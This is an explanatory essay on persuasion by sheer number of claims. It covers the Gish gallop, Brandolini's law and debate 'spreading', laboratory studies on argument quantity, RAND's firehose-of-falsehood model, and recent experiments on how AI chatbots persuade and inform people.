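# Persuasion by Number of Claims: The Gish Gallop, Information Density and the Cost of Refutation

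## The Gish gallop, the bullshit asymmetry principle and how claims are counted

Persuasion by number of claims is the attempt to change people's minds by giving them many separate assertions instead of developing one or two. Anyone can state a claim in a few seconds, but a listener may need minutes or days to check it. People who study the practice disagree about how it works. Some think the claims overwhelm an audience that cannot check them all. Others think the audience changes its mind because the claims provide evidence. A third view is that extra claims, if they are weak, damage the case they accompany. In 2025 researchers tested these ideas on a large scale by having chatbots argue politics with tens of thousands of people and counting the chatbots' claims. Much of the vocabulary is older and comes from a creationist's lecture tours and an Italian television show.

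### Duane Gish's debates

Duane Gish was a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research, an American organisation that argues against evolution. He travelled the country debating scientists, and Trott (1994), in *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish*, put the number of these debates at far over 300. Scientists who were due to debate Gish or his colleagues often called the anthropologist Eugenie Scott, who directed the National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution. She mostly advised them not to debate. Scott (1994), in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, coined the phrase "Gish Gallop" for a format in which the creationist talks for 45 minutes or an hour while the biologist listens, and the biologist then has no hope of answering everything.

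Her example of a sentence that outruns its answer concerns the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. The creationist mentions that Gould, a famous evolutionist, said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The biologist now has to explain that Gould was disputing how fast species change and not whether they change, and then that a scientist's fame is no proof of his conclusions. Even a speaker who disposes of a handful of such points leaves the audience with what Scott called the "Yeah, but..." syndrome: perhaps the creationist was wrong about radiometric dating, but why did nobody answer the question about polonium halos? (These are tiny rings of discoloration in rock, which some creationists cite as evidence of a sudden creation.)

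Scott was willing to face creationists on radio or television because she could interrupt them there. For formal debates she proposed narrow topics and short turns: ten minutes for one side, five for the reply, two for a follow-up, and then the same with the roles reversed. By her account, the Institute refused to debate whenever anyone proposed those terms.

The phrase stayed mostly within arguments about evolution for some fifteen years. The word history *Gish gallop* (2024) traces its spread first to about 2010, when the physicist Greg Gbur applied it to a web page listing 24 supposed counterexamples to relativity, and then to the 2012 American presidential campaign. Gbur's use stretched the idea, because a web page has no opponent and no time limit. He complained that the sheer amount of "evidence" would sway readers without their looking closely at any of it.

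The definitions also differ on whether the claims must be false or weak. The word history describes a series of falsehoods and shoddy arguments, and in 1994 Scott herself wrote of "torrents of error". The newspaper column *Why no one should ever debate Trump or RFK Jr* (2023), however, quotes her as saying that the galloper pours out information, "accurate or not", that the opponent cannot refute in the time available. Scott had seen the cell biologist Kenneth Miller use accurate claims this way against Gish, rapidly listing reasons why the science did not support creationism. In Miller's recollection, Gish complained that this was unfair and demanded more time, the moderator (himself a creationist) refused, and Gish stood up so angrily that he nearly knocked over the table. Scott's organisation, NCSE, places the debate at the University of Arizona in Tucson on 12 February 1982. The story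 comes from two of Gish's opponents, four decades later, so details such as the table may be exaggerated. Miller's tactic was still plainly a gallop, and most biologists would consider his claims true.

### Brandolini's saying

On 11 January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini posted on Twitter what he called the bullshit asymmetry principle, which states that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. Many people now call it Brandolini's law. He later explained that he had been reading *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book on quick and deliberate judgement, and had then watched the former Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi face the journalist Marco Travaglio on a talk show.

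Judging by the dates, the programme was probably *Servizio Pubblico*. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Servizio Pubblico, duello Berlusconi-Santoro. Chi ha vinto?*, more than eight million people watched Berlusconi on the show on Thursday 10 January, the evening before the post. Late in the broadcast Travaglio delivered a monologue against him, and Berlusconi responded by taking out a note and reading through Travaglio's own court cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Italy’s Berlusconi squares off against TV host* (2013) describes the note as a list of libel rulings. Brandolini may have been reacting to this list, but his short explanation does not specify which part of the broadcast provoked him.

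The English clergyman George Horne made the same complaint long before Brandolini's tweet, in *Letters on infidelity*, a defence of Christianity against sceptics published at Oxford in 1784. In a passage reproduced on the website Historical Apologetics, Horne says that an ignorant person can ask in three lines a question that takes a learned one thirty pages to answer. He also says, as Brandolini does not, that the same question comes back the next year as if nobody had answered it, and that people in general like short objections better than long answers.

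Neither Horne nor Brandolini measured anything, so evidence is needed to tell whether ten is the right factor. Brandolini's principle still helps to explain the gallop. The principle concerns the effort of answering a single claim, and in a gallop the speaker makes many such claims while the time for reply is limited. Suppose every claim takes 15 seconds to make and 150 seconds to answer. A speaker with 45 minutes can make 180 claims, and an opponent with another 45 minutes can answer 18 of them. Halving both turns halves both numbers, so the opponent still answers one claim in ten. On this arithmetic, the narrow topic in Scott's proposal is more useful than the short turns, because it restricts how many different claims the speaker can bring in.

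### Number, length, speed and falsehood

People who accuse someone of galloping often mean four things at once. Number is how many separate claims a message contains. Length is how many words or minutes it takes up. Speed is how fast the words or claims reach the audience. Falsehood is how many of the claims are untrue.

Length, number of claims, speed and falsehood do not always occur together. An hour's lecture that develops a single idea is long but contains few claims. The list of 24 counterexamples to relativity makes many claims, but a reader could spend a month on it. If two debaters make the same ten points, one in two minutes and the other in twenty, only the first leaves the opponent struggling to take notes. Miller's list against Gish presented many claims quickly, none of them false, and debaters have a separate name, "squid ink", for a torrent of accurate and relevant facts.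 Falsehood also doesn't require length or many claims, since a six-word message can be false.

The Gould example is more awkward because the creationist's sentence about him is short, contains one claim, and may accurately report what Gould said. The error is in what the audience will conclude from it.

The differences matter for remedies as well as definitions. A rule against false statements would not have stopped Miller, and a time limit would not limit a web page. The differences also matter when interpreting experiments. If long messages full of facts persuade better than short ones without facts, the reason may be the number of claims, the length, or something else that tends to come with both.

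### How an experiment measures persuasion

Most of the recent evidence comes from conversations with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. A prompt is the written instruction it receives along with the conversation, such as "be as persuasive as you can". Post-training is further training that adjusts the model's behaviour after this initial learning. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and researchers can use it to make a model more persuasive, for example by training it on conversations that changed people's minds.

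Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant first rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with statements about one issue and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with a model instructed to move them towards a particular position. Conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again.

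The study randomly assigned each person to a model and to one of eight prompts for that model. One prompt instructed the model to tell stories, another to appeal to the person's moral values, and another to cite what similar people believe. The information prompt instructed it to present a lot of facts and evidence. A plain version gave no strategy.

The researchers also randomly assigned some participants to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the conversation group's average final rating minus the control group's. For example, suppose both groups start at 48, and the conversation group finishes at 59 and the control group at 50 (these numbers are invented). The effect is 9 points, not 11, because ratings rose by two points even without a persuasive conversation. The ratings from before the conversation mainly make the estimate more precise, since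 the researchers can adjust for where each person began.

Researchers report the result in percentage points. An effect of nine points could mean that everyone shifted a little or that a few people shifted a lot, not necessarily that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Percentage points also differ from percentages. If one prompt moves people by 8 points and another by 10, the second is two points, or 25%, more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues write in their abstract that prompting raised persuasiveness by as much as 27%, which is a gain of a little over two points on the 100-point scale.

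Unlike in Scott's debates, participants in these experiments faced the model alone, with no opponent who had to answer it. The design can therefore show how a large number of claims affects a listener, but it provides little evidence about the effect on a rival speaker.

### Counting and checking the claims

The participants and models produced more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, far too many for people to check, so Hackenburg and colleagues had language models do most of the checking in two steps. First, OpenAI's GPT-4o read each message from a persuading model and extracted every fact-checkable claim, meaning a statement that someone could look up and find true or false. This gave 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, so many messages contained none. Then a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short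 justification and links to any sources it had used. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

An invented passage shows what this involves:

> Free bus travel for teenagers is simply the fair thing to do. The city of Norvale introduced it in 2019, and teenagers' bus trips rose by 30% within two years. The scheme costs the council £4 million a year, which is less than it spends on repairing roads. What parent could object to that?

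The passage contains four checkable claims. The second sentence contains two, the date of the scheme and the rise in trips, and the third contains two more, the cost and the comparison with road repairs. The opening sentence is a value judgement and the closing question makes no checkable claim, so neither adds to the count.

Suppose the checking model scores the four claims 95, 40, 90 and 70. Three scores are above 50, so 75% of the claims count as accurate, and the average score is about 74.

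The count involves some judgement. Another reader might treat the cost and the comparison as one claim and count three. The procedure also leaves out the suggestion that free travel caused the extra trips, which the passage never states but which is the main thing a reader would take from it. Four true claims can still leave a false impression, as the sentence about Gould did.

To check the models' counts and ratings, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count and score the claims in 198 messages themselves. The messages were chosen so that the number of claims ran evenly from 0 to 10 and the average accuracy evenly from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared the average of the two fact-checkers' results with the model's result for each message. The correlation was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

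Those correlations are high enough that the counts are hard to dismiss as noise. But a correlation only shows that people and model agree on which messages contain more claims, and a model that always found twice as many claims as the fact-checkers would still score a perfect 1. Choosing messages that cover the whole range evenly also tends to raise a correlation above what an ordinary batch of messages would give. All 198 messages came from one persuading model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the test gives less assurance about the counts for the other models.

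In the version of the paper that *Science* accepted, Hackenburg and colleagues define information density as the "number of fact-checkable claims made by AI in a conversation". The name is a little misleading, because this is a total and density normally means an amount per unit. A conversation with 20 claims in 2,000 words has a higher information density by this definition than one with 10 claims in 500 words, although the shorter conversation has twice as many claims per word. The total can rise because the model puts more facts into each sentence, because it writes longer messages, or because the user continues for ten turns instead of two.

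The researchers partly address this by comparing average counts across the eight randomly assigned prompts instead of comparing talkative participants with quiet ones. But a prompt that asks for many facts may well produce longer messages too, so this does not separate the number of claims from length. A finding that persuasion rises with information density therefore concerns the total amount of factual material people received, and it leaves open whether the same claims in fewer words would have been as persuasive.

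## The view that many claims persuade because nobody can check them all

On this view, a listener who hears forty claims in an evening has no time to look them all up, and an opponent has no time to answer them all before the moderator stops the debate. The listener still has to form an opinion, and so relies on things that are easy to notice, such as which side made more points and which points went unanswered. This is usually reasonable, because someone with a good case usually has several reasons for it, and someone who ignores an objection often has no answer to it. A speaker who piles up claims without caring whether they are true exploits these habits.

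On this account, a false claim helps the speaker as much as a true one if nobody has time to check it.

### How an unanswered point becomes a conceded one

Scott's complaint about Gish assumed that an audience holds unanswered points against the biologist. She based this on years of watching debates and did not survey the audiences. In American school and college debating, however, judges by convention count unanswered points against the side that failed to answer them.

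Policy debate, in which two teams of two argue before a judge about a change in government policy, shows this best. According to *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013), a textbook from the National Speech & Debate Association, every debater gives one eight-minute speech and one five-minute rebuttal, so both teams speak for the same total time. But the order of speeches leaves one team short of time. The team opposing the change gives its second long speech and its first rebuttal back to back, with only three minutes of questions between them. The other team then has a single five-minute rebuttal to answer thirteen minutes of material. If the opposing team made one argument every 30 seconds (an invented rate), its rivals would have 26 arguments to answer and less than 12 seconds for each.

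Debaters call it "spreading", a blend of "speed" and "reading", when a speaker deliberately makes more arguments than an opponent has time to answer. The novelist Ben Lerner, a former national champion in another speaking event, describes the practice in *The Topeka School*, and a debate blog post, The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020), reprints the passage. Debaters in the novel practise with a pen between their teeth and read evidence backwards, so that understanding the words will not slow them down. One of them reads at 340 words a minute. The Harvard Gazette (2018) puts ordinary conversation at about 150.

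Spreading works because a "dropped" argument, one the other team doesn't answer, counts as conceded. The judge and the debaters record every argument and answer in shorthand, so a missing answer shows up as a gap. McCordick (2017), a former high school debater writing in the magazine *America*, recalls that judges accepted a dropped argument as true "no matter how inane it was", and remembers debaters arguing that a new retirement programme would start a nuclear war. This rule removes most of the penalty for a bad argument, since the opponent has to use time answering it whether it is good or bad.

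The convention seems to be more custom than written rule. Decorabilia (2011), a blog about debating, quoted official guidance for judges to decide on the central questions and disregard insignificant dropped arguments. A commenter replied that judges in their area, experienced or not, generally treated dropped arguments as conceded anyway. In a comment under McCordick's article, a man who had judged for eight years wrote that no rule required judges to give every argument equal value, but his colleagues did so. Part of the reason may be convenience, since a judge can explain a decision in one sentence by pointing to a gap in the notes, while explaining why one argument was better than another takes much longer.

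Organisers have introduced slower debate formats, but debaters have sped up in those too. By McCordick's account, one format was created after an executive of Phillips Petroleum, then the main sponsor of the national league, complained that the 1979 championship was incomprehensible. In 2002 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pushed for another that any reasonably informed person could follow. Complaints about speed are older than either format. The 3NR's *Debaters Have Been Criticized For Speaking Too Fast For Over 100 Years* (2020) cites an article that a Minnesota professor published in 1918. David Cheshier, a director of debate at Georgia State University who wrote a column for coaches and students, compared the situation to a "tragedy of the commons", in which each debater gains by going faster and no single judge gains much by resisting.

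This history supports the view up to a point. Competitors found that making more arguments than the other side could answer was a good way to win, and they found this again each time the organisers changed the format. But their judges wrote everything down and treated silence as agreement. In Lerner's novel, highly ranked teams that spread in front of untrained judges lose in the early rounds. The novel is fiction, but Lerner knew the circuit, and it suggests that the tactic depends heavily on the scoring.

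### The defence of speed as a skill

Many coaches defend fast debate and deny that the number of arguments wins by itself. Cheshier told students who kept losing to faster teams that speed was not the only reason. A speaker who normally has to answer five or six major arguments may face fifteen from a fast opponent, which exposes weak preparation, but one who did the research beforehand can cope. Cheshier reported that his colleagues disagreed about how to respond. A former Northwestern coach had little patience with students who complained, because she thought the necessary skills were not hard to learn. A Wake Forest coach thought speed drills were a waste of time.

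In Seith's *Speed Debate*, a report for parents, Melissa Wade of the Emory National Debate Institute argues that debate students learn to think quickly and listen critically, with a concentration that most people lack. A debater recorded by the USC Digital Folklore Archives similarly described spreading as training in answering many complicated arguments in a short time.

These benefits depend on both teams knowing the convention, having studied the same topic for a year, and being able to practise. A biologist who met Gish for the first time had none of these advantages, and neither did the audience. For Lerner's narrator, the closest everyday equivalents are small print and the hurried warnings at the end of drug advertisements. The company has disclosed the information and the customer has not objected, so the law may treat the matter as settled. Even if everything in the small print is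 accurate, the customer has no practical chance to examine it.

### Number as a sign of strength

Ordinary listeners keep no record of which arguments went unanswered, so the view needs another explanation of how number affects them. One is the rule of thumb that "length implies strength", which Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) describe in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*. If people find over the years that compelling messages tend to be longer and more detailed than weak ones, they may learn to trust long messages without examining their content.

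The psychologist Shelly Chaiken suggested in 1982 that people may use surface features of a message as shortcuts, as they already did with features of the speaker. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave the number of arguments a similar role in a separate theory, the elaboration likelihood model, which describes two ways a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, people think about the arguments and are persuaded if their own thoughts are favourable. On the peripheral route, they respond to some surface feature and do little thinking. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* explains that people take the peripheral route when they lack the motivation or ability to follow the substance, and that the surface features that move them include the speaker's apparent expertise and the number of arguments.

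Petty and Cacioppo tested quantity directly in a paper of 1984. They gave students a message with either three arguments or nine. The arguments were either all cogent or all specious, and the issue was either one that would affect the student personally (high involvement) or one that would not (low involvement). Crossing these choices produced eight groups, and the results fell into a clear pattern:

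| | Cogent arguments | Specious arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Low involvement | Nine persuaded more than three | Nine persuaded more than three |
| High involvement | Nine persuaded more than three | Nine persuaded less than three |

The low-involvement row is the best laboratory evidence for the view. Students with no stake in the issue agreed more with nine arguments than with three, even when all nine were bad. Students with a stake responded to the quality of the arguments, so additional bad ones reduced their support for the speaker.

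"Specious" here describes how people reacted to an argument, not whether it was true or logically sound. *A Normative And Empirical Approach (2002)*, a conference paper on these materials, quotes Petty and Cacioppo's definition: an argument is weak if people who have been told to think about it come up with mostly unfavourable thoughts. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected that this protects the theory from failure. If supposedly strong and weak arguments persuaded careful readers equally well, researchers could decide that the arguments had not really differed in strength.

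Other experiments on the number of arguments are less encouraging for this view. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people a message with two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Some readers expected to discuss the message's topic at a later session (high involvement), and others expected to discuss a different topic (low involvement). Six arguments changed more minds than two among the high-involvement readers. Low-involvement readers were influenced by whether they liked the communicator, and the number of arguments made no difference to them.

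That fits poorly with the idea that inattentive people count arguments. The size of the increase cannot explain the conflict, because Chaiken tripled the number of arguments, and so did Petty and Cacioppo. More likely, Chaiken's inattentive readers already had an easy cue in the communicator's likability and did not need another. If so, the number of arguments is one of several shortcuts, and it may have little effect when a listener already has strong feelings about the speaker.

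*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports a later experiment that compared nine arguments with three. The researchers created high involvement by letting students vote on their own final examination questions. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality. Neither number nor involvement had a significant main effect, meaning an effect averaged over the other factor. If nine arguments had clearly swayed the uninvolved students and left the involved ones unmoved, nine should have been slightly more persuasive on average. This result also weakens the case, but does not refute it, because a small experiment can miss a small difference. Together, the experiments show that the number of arguments can work as a cue, but not reliably.

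### The firehose of falsehood

The most influential application of this view is Paul and Matthews (2016), *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, about Russian propaganda since the 2008 war in Georgia. The paper identifies four features of this propaganda: high volume through many channels; rapid, continuous and repetitive output; no commitment to objective reality; and no commitment to consistency.

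Their examples include a former paid commenter, who said that he and his colleagues each had to post 135 comments of at least 200 characters in a twelve-hour shift, or about one every five minutes. When a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russian sources offered numerous explanations, few of them plausible. Propagandists who do not check facts can also publish before reporters have finished checking.

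Paul and Matthews used findings from experimental psychology to explain why this might work. Most of the findings are about one feature at a time, and applying them to Russian propaganda is Paul and Matthews's own inference.

| Feature | What researchers had tested | What Paul and Matthews inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and many channels | Several sources with different arguments persuade more than one source does; when interest is low, the number of arguments can matter more than their quality | Paid commenters, fake accounts and proxy news sites persuade a public in the same way |
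| Speed and repetition | People rate statements they have met before as more truthful | The first account of a news event keeps its hold even if the propagandist invented it |
| No commitment to truth | In mock trials, witnesses who give trivial details seem more credible; people go on using information after a retraction | Audiences accept a share of the invented stories, and the share grows as they forget where they heard them |
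| No commitment to consistency | A change of position can persuade if people see a good reason for it; contradictions do damage when people examine them closely | Contradictions between channels cost the propagandist little |

They do not measure how Russian propaganda affected anyone's opinions. They call their review of the literature concise and not exhaustive, and write only that Russia "seems to have enjoyed some success". Paul made a stronger claim in a talk later that year. RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016) quotes him rejecting the idea that credibility is king, because "volume is associated with persuasiveness".

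The paper cites little evidence on the narrower matter of how many claims a speaker makes. Paul and Matthews cite one work for the statement that number can outweigh quality, a 1987 article by Joseph Alba and Howard Marmorstein on how consumers make decisions. Much of the other evidence concerns repetition of the same message, whereas a Gish gallop consists of many different claims, each of which the speaker may make only once. *Repeated Messages* summarises an experiment, published by Cacioppo and Petty in 1979, in which people's objections to a repeated message first declined and then increased, apparently because the audience became bored or irritated. They also found almost no correlation between how many arguments people remembered and how far their attitudes moved, so a message can apparently still affect people's attitudes after they have forgotten its contents.

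A large volume of messages can also help a propagandist without persuading anyone. Paul and Matthews point out that it uses up people's attention and crowds out competing reports. Someone who has heard six accounts of a plane crash may believe none of them and stop looking for the true one. This effect fits the view that claims overwhelm people, but an experiment that measures agreement before and after a conversation would not detect it.

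### Attentive listeners

The obvious objection is that careful people notice bad arguments. The high-involvement students of 1984 did, and they were not alone. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that when an issue mattered to people personally, the quality of the arguments was the main influence on their attitudes, and when it did not, the expertise of the source was. A galloper with poor material should therefore lose the part of the audience that cares most. (Experiments on dilution, in which weak points drag down strong ones, push the same objection further.)

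Defenders of the view reply that few people pay attention to most topics. Paul and Matthews write that people are often "cognitively lazy" and use shortcuts when they have too much information. This is plausible, since the same person may study a proposal that affects her own rent and skim one about fisheries. But experiments like those of 1981 and 1984 cannot show how common inattention is, because the researchers decided how many students went into each group. Personal involvement is not a dependable sign of careful thinking either. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, notes that theorists generally expected people with a stake in the outcome to judge messages fairly even-handedly, and that studies testing this had given "somewhat unstable" results.

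One better reply is that attention requires ability as well as interest. Even a keen listener has only as long as the speaker allows, and the speaker may be on the fifth claim by the time she has thought about the first. People who care about a subject may then have to rely on the same shortcuts as people who do not. Petty and Cacioppo's students had the message in writing, which made the weak arguments easier to catch than they would be in a fast speech.

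The other reply depends on what "specious" meant in 1984, when it described arguments that students could recognise as poor by thinking about them. Thinking is not enough to expose a plausible but false statistic or an invented report with a convincing title, because someone has to look them up. The creationist's question about polonium halos was similar, since a person could follow it closely, care a great deal about the answer and still be unable to judge it without some geology. Such a claim might well have counted as cogent by Petty and Cacioppo's test, and their results would then suggest that nine such claims would move attentive people more than three. Those people would, however, be weighing the claims as evidence rather than using the number of claims as a shortcut.

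## The view that many claims persuade by giving people evidence

People who think about a claim and find it convincing may be responding to evidence. On this view, a message changes minds when it contains relevant facts that the audience did not already have, and messages with more claims persuade better because they usually contain more of those facts. Someone who hears five good reasons to doubt a rumour should doubt it more than someone who hears one. The view could also explain why language models persuade well, since a model can draw on facts about far more subjects than any one person can.

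*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this view. It uses conspiracy theories as a hard test, because many psychologists regard belief in them as almost immune to facts. Believers often distrust official sources and can explain away contrary evidence as part of the plot. Yet in experiments the same researchers published in 2024, conversations with a language model reduced these beliefs for at least two months. The model gave facts, but it was also fluent, patient, polite and, as far as participants knew, neutral. The 2026 experiments removed such features one at a time to see which ones the effect depended on.

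### Removing one feature at a time

Costello and colleagues recruited American adults online and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and explain why. A language model summarized each answer in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated it at least 50, and their average rating was about 81. These participants then had three rounds of conversation with a model that argued against the theory, and rated the same sentence again.

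In the first experiment, which used GPT-4, the researchers randomly assigned 1,290 participants to the original conversation (the baseline) or to one of seven variations.

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) | Words from the model | Claims from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 | 1,226 | 26.2 |
| No Facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | 829 | 7.1 |
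| Just-the-Facts | The model had to inform people instead of persuading them | 11.6 | 1,340 | 33.2 |
| Concise | The model had to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 | 588 | 17.7 |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 | 1,262 | 28.0 |
| Overt | Participants knew the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 1,254 | 27.0 |
| Abstracted Summary | The sentence people rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 | 1,229 | 27.1 |
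| Belief-First Rating | People rated the sentence before describing their evidence | 10.3 | 1,258 | 28.7 |

Only the No Facts condition differed clearly from the baseline. Its prompt banned counterevidence, alternative explanations and critical thinking, although the model still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. The model used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings instead. In 91% of these conversations, its opening message asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. After adjusting for participants' starting beliefs, the effect was about seven points smaller than in the baseline. Because the prompt banned both facts and reasoning, the result shows that the two together matter, but not how well a bare list of facts would have worked.

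The other comparisons are imprecise. Costello and colleagues warn that with groups of this size they could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the baseline effect. Politeness or apparent neutrality may therefore help a little, but the results make it unlikely that either is the main cause.

The second experiment had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Among people who had the baseline conversation, belief in their theories fell by 14.6 points. It fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions, so rating the same sentence twice explains little of the first group's drop. A third group, Single Message, read one message that answered their stated reasons but could not reply to it, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. The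 single message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to slightly over 100%.

People were also probably not just deferring to a machine. Those who distrusted AI changed their minds less, but even at one standard deviation below average trust, the conversations lowered belief by about 10.7 points more than the control conversations did. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI.

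### Number against relevance

These results are good evidence that facts and arguments matter, but much weaker evidence that the number of facts matters, and some are evidence against it.

In the Concise version, the model wrote fewer than half as many words as in the baseline and made about a third fewer claims, but the effect was no smaller. It was 2.7 points larger in the adjusted comparison, though that could easily be chance, since the 95% credible interval (the range in which the true difference very probably lies) ran from 1.5 points smaller than the baseline to 6.9 points larger. If persuasion were proportional to the number of claims, cutting a third of them would have reduced the effect by about 3.5 points, and the interval excludes a reduction that large. Just-the-Facts produced nearly twice as many claims as Concise, and belief fell no further.

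The number of claims could still matter in two ways. Returns could diminish, with the first dozen claims producing most of the effect and later ones adding little. The comparison between Single Message and the full conversation would fit this, because the single message contained 18.8 claims, against 42.6 in the full conversation, and had most of the effect. Alternatively, persuasion could depend on claims per word. Concise replies contained about 3.0 claims per hundred words and baseline replies about 2.2, so the result for concise replies would fit this explanation. Experiments that vary throughput, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time, test the effect of volume more directly.

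Costello and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 extract the specific factual claims from each of the model's messages and Gemini 3 Flash sort them into six kinds. Nearly half of the claims in the first experiment were specific empirical ones, for example that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. Across 1,963 conversations from both experiments, each additional claim of this kind was associated with almost no change in how far belief fell (an estimate of −0.003 points, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.09). On these figures, twenty more such claims would change the fall by at most about two points in either direction.

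That is only a correlation. The model may list more facts for a stubborn participant who keeps raising objections, which would hide a real benefit. Belief fell somewhat more, however, in conversations with a larger share of claims that reasoned about the theory, such as that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for fifty years. It fell less in conversations with a larger share of moral and political claims.

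Another analysis separates the number of claims from their relevance more clearly. GPT-4o rated how heavily the model's first message relied on each of 16 strategies, which the researchers combined into five groups. Belief fell further when the message relied heavily on rebutting the participant's own points with evidence and argument, or on citing sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no detectable difference. In the baseline conversations, first messages with more claims tended to score lower on rebuttal (a correlation of −0.30). This may be because a message can answer one objection thoroughly with few facts, or list many background facts without answering any objection.

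Costello and colleagues suggest that what matters may be "not the volume of facts per se but the *right* counterevidence". Someone who believes a theory about the Kennedy assassination may base it on one witness or one detail of the forensic report, and a model can often answer that particular point when few of their friends could. On this reading, the model's advantage is that it has more evidence to choose from, though it may need only a few pieces to change someone's mind. The researchers therefore think that people might do as well as models if they could supply comparable evidence.

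Similar results exist outside conspiracy theories. The information prompt was the most effective strategy in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Costello and colleagues cite work on the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections in which models became much less persuasive when researchers kept them from using factual claims. Like No Facts, the election work tested removing facts altogether, which is different from reducing their number.

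### What people learn from chatbots

If claims persuade by giving people evidence, people should be better informed after a conversation. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in Britain. The researchers first surveyed 2,499 adults just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, and the researchers estimated that this group made up as many as 13% of eligible voters.

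They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people. In the first trial, participants used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy). Before and after, they rated their agreement with statements, half of them true and half false. Compared with topics people had not researched, research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones. Chatbots were about as effective as search, and using them took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search.

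In a further trial, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side of the issue or to flatter participants by supporting whatever they already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed how much people learned. A model told to persuade can therefore still leave people with more accurate beliefs. The UK AI Security Institute, where six of the nine authors work, concluded from these trials that chatbots leave people better informed.

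Chatbots and search may not work equally well. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, but their interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The learning effect was only 0.26 on the same scale, so a difference within that interval could make one method noticeably better than the other. The trials also did not vary the number of claims, so they cannot show whether a chatbot that makes more claims teaches people more.

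People can also learn something without changing their political commitments. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35 could discuss their policy priorities with a voting-advice chatbot. They learned a lot but did not adopt a party as a result. This is compatible with the evidence view, because finding out what a party proposes doesn't necessarily give someone a reason to join it.

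Receiving evidence also doesn't necessarily make people better at judging it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people over a month to judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. A chatbot that argued from evidence improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15.3% lower than at the start. The study is small, and boredom with the task could explain some of the decline, but participants apparently learned about particular stories without learning how to check new ones.

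### How far ten weak claims should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to work out how much a list of claims ought to persuade. It is simplest with odds. A belief of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the conclusion is false:

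odds afterwards = odds beforehand × ratio for claim 1 × ratio for claim 2 × … × ratio for claim 10

Suppose a campaigner argues that free bus travel improves teenagers' school attendance (all the numbers here are invented). Attendance changes for many reasons, so suppose it rises in 60% of towns with free travel if the policy works and in 50% if it has no effect. A report that attendance rose in one town then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2. On its own, it should raise a listener's belief that the policy works from 50% to only about 55%. Ten such reports, if independent, have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. The odds become 6.2 to 1, and the belief rises to 6.2 / 7.2, or about 86%.

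So a long list of weak claims can justify a large change of mind, and a listener who responds to the length of the list need not be lazy or confused. A short message can do as well, because a single claim that is about six times more likely if the conclusion is true than if it is false has the same effect as all ten weak ones. An answer to the exact point on which someone's belief rests might be such a claim.

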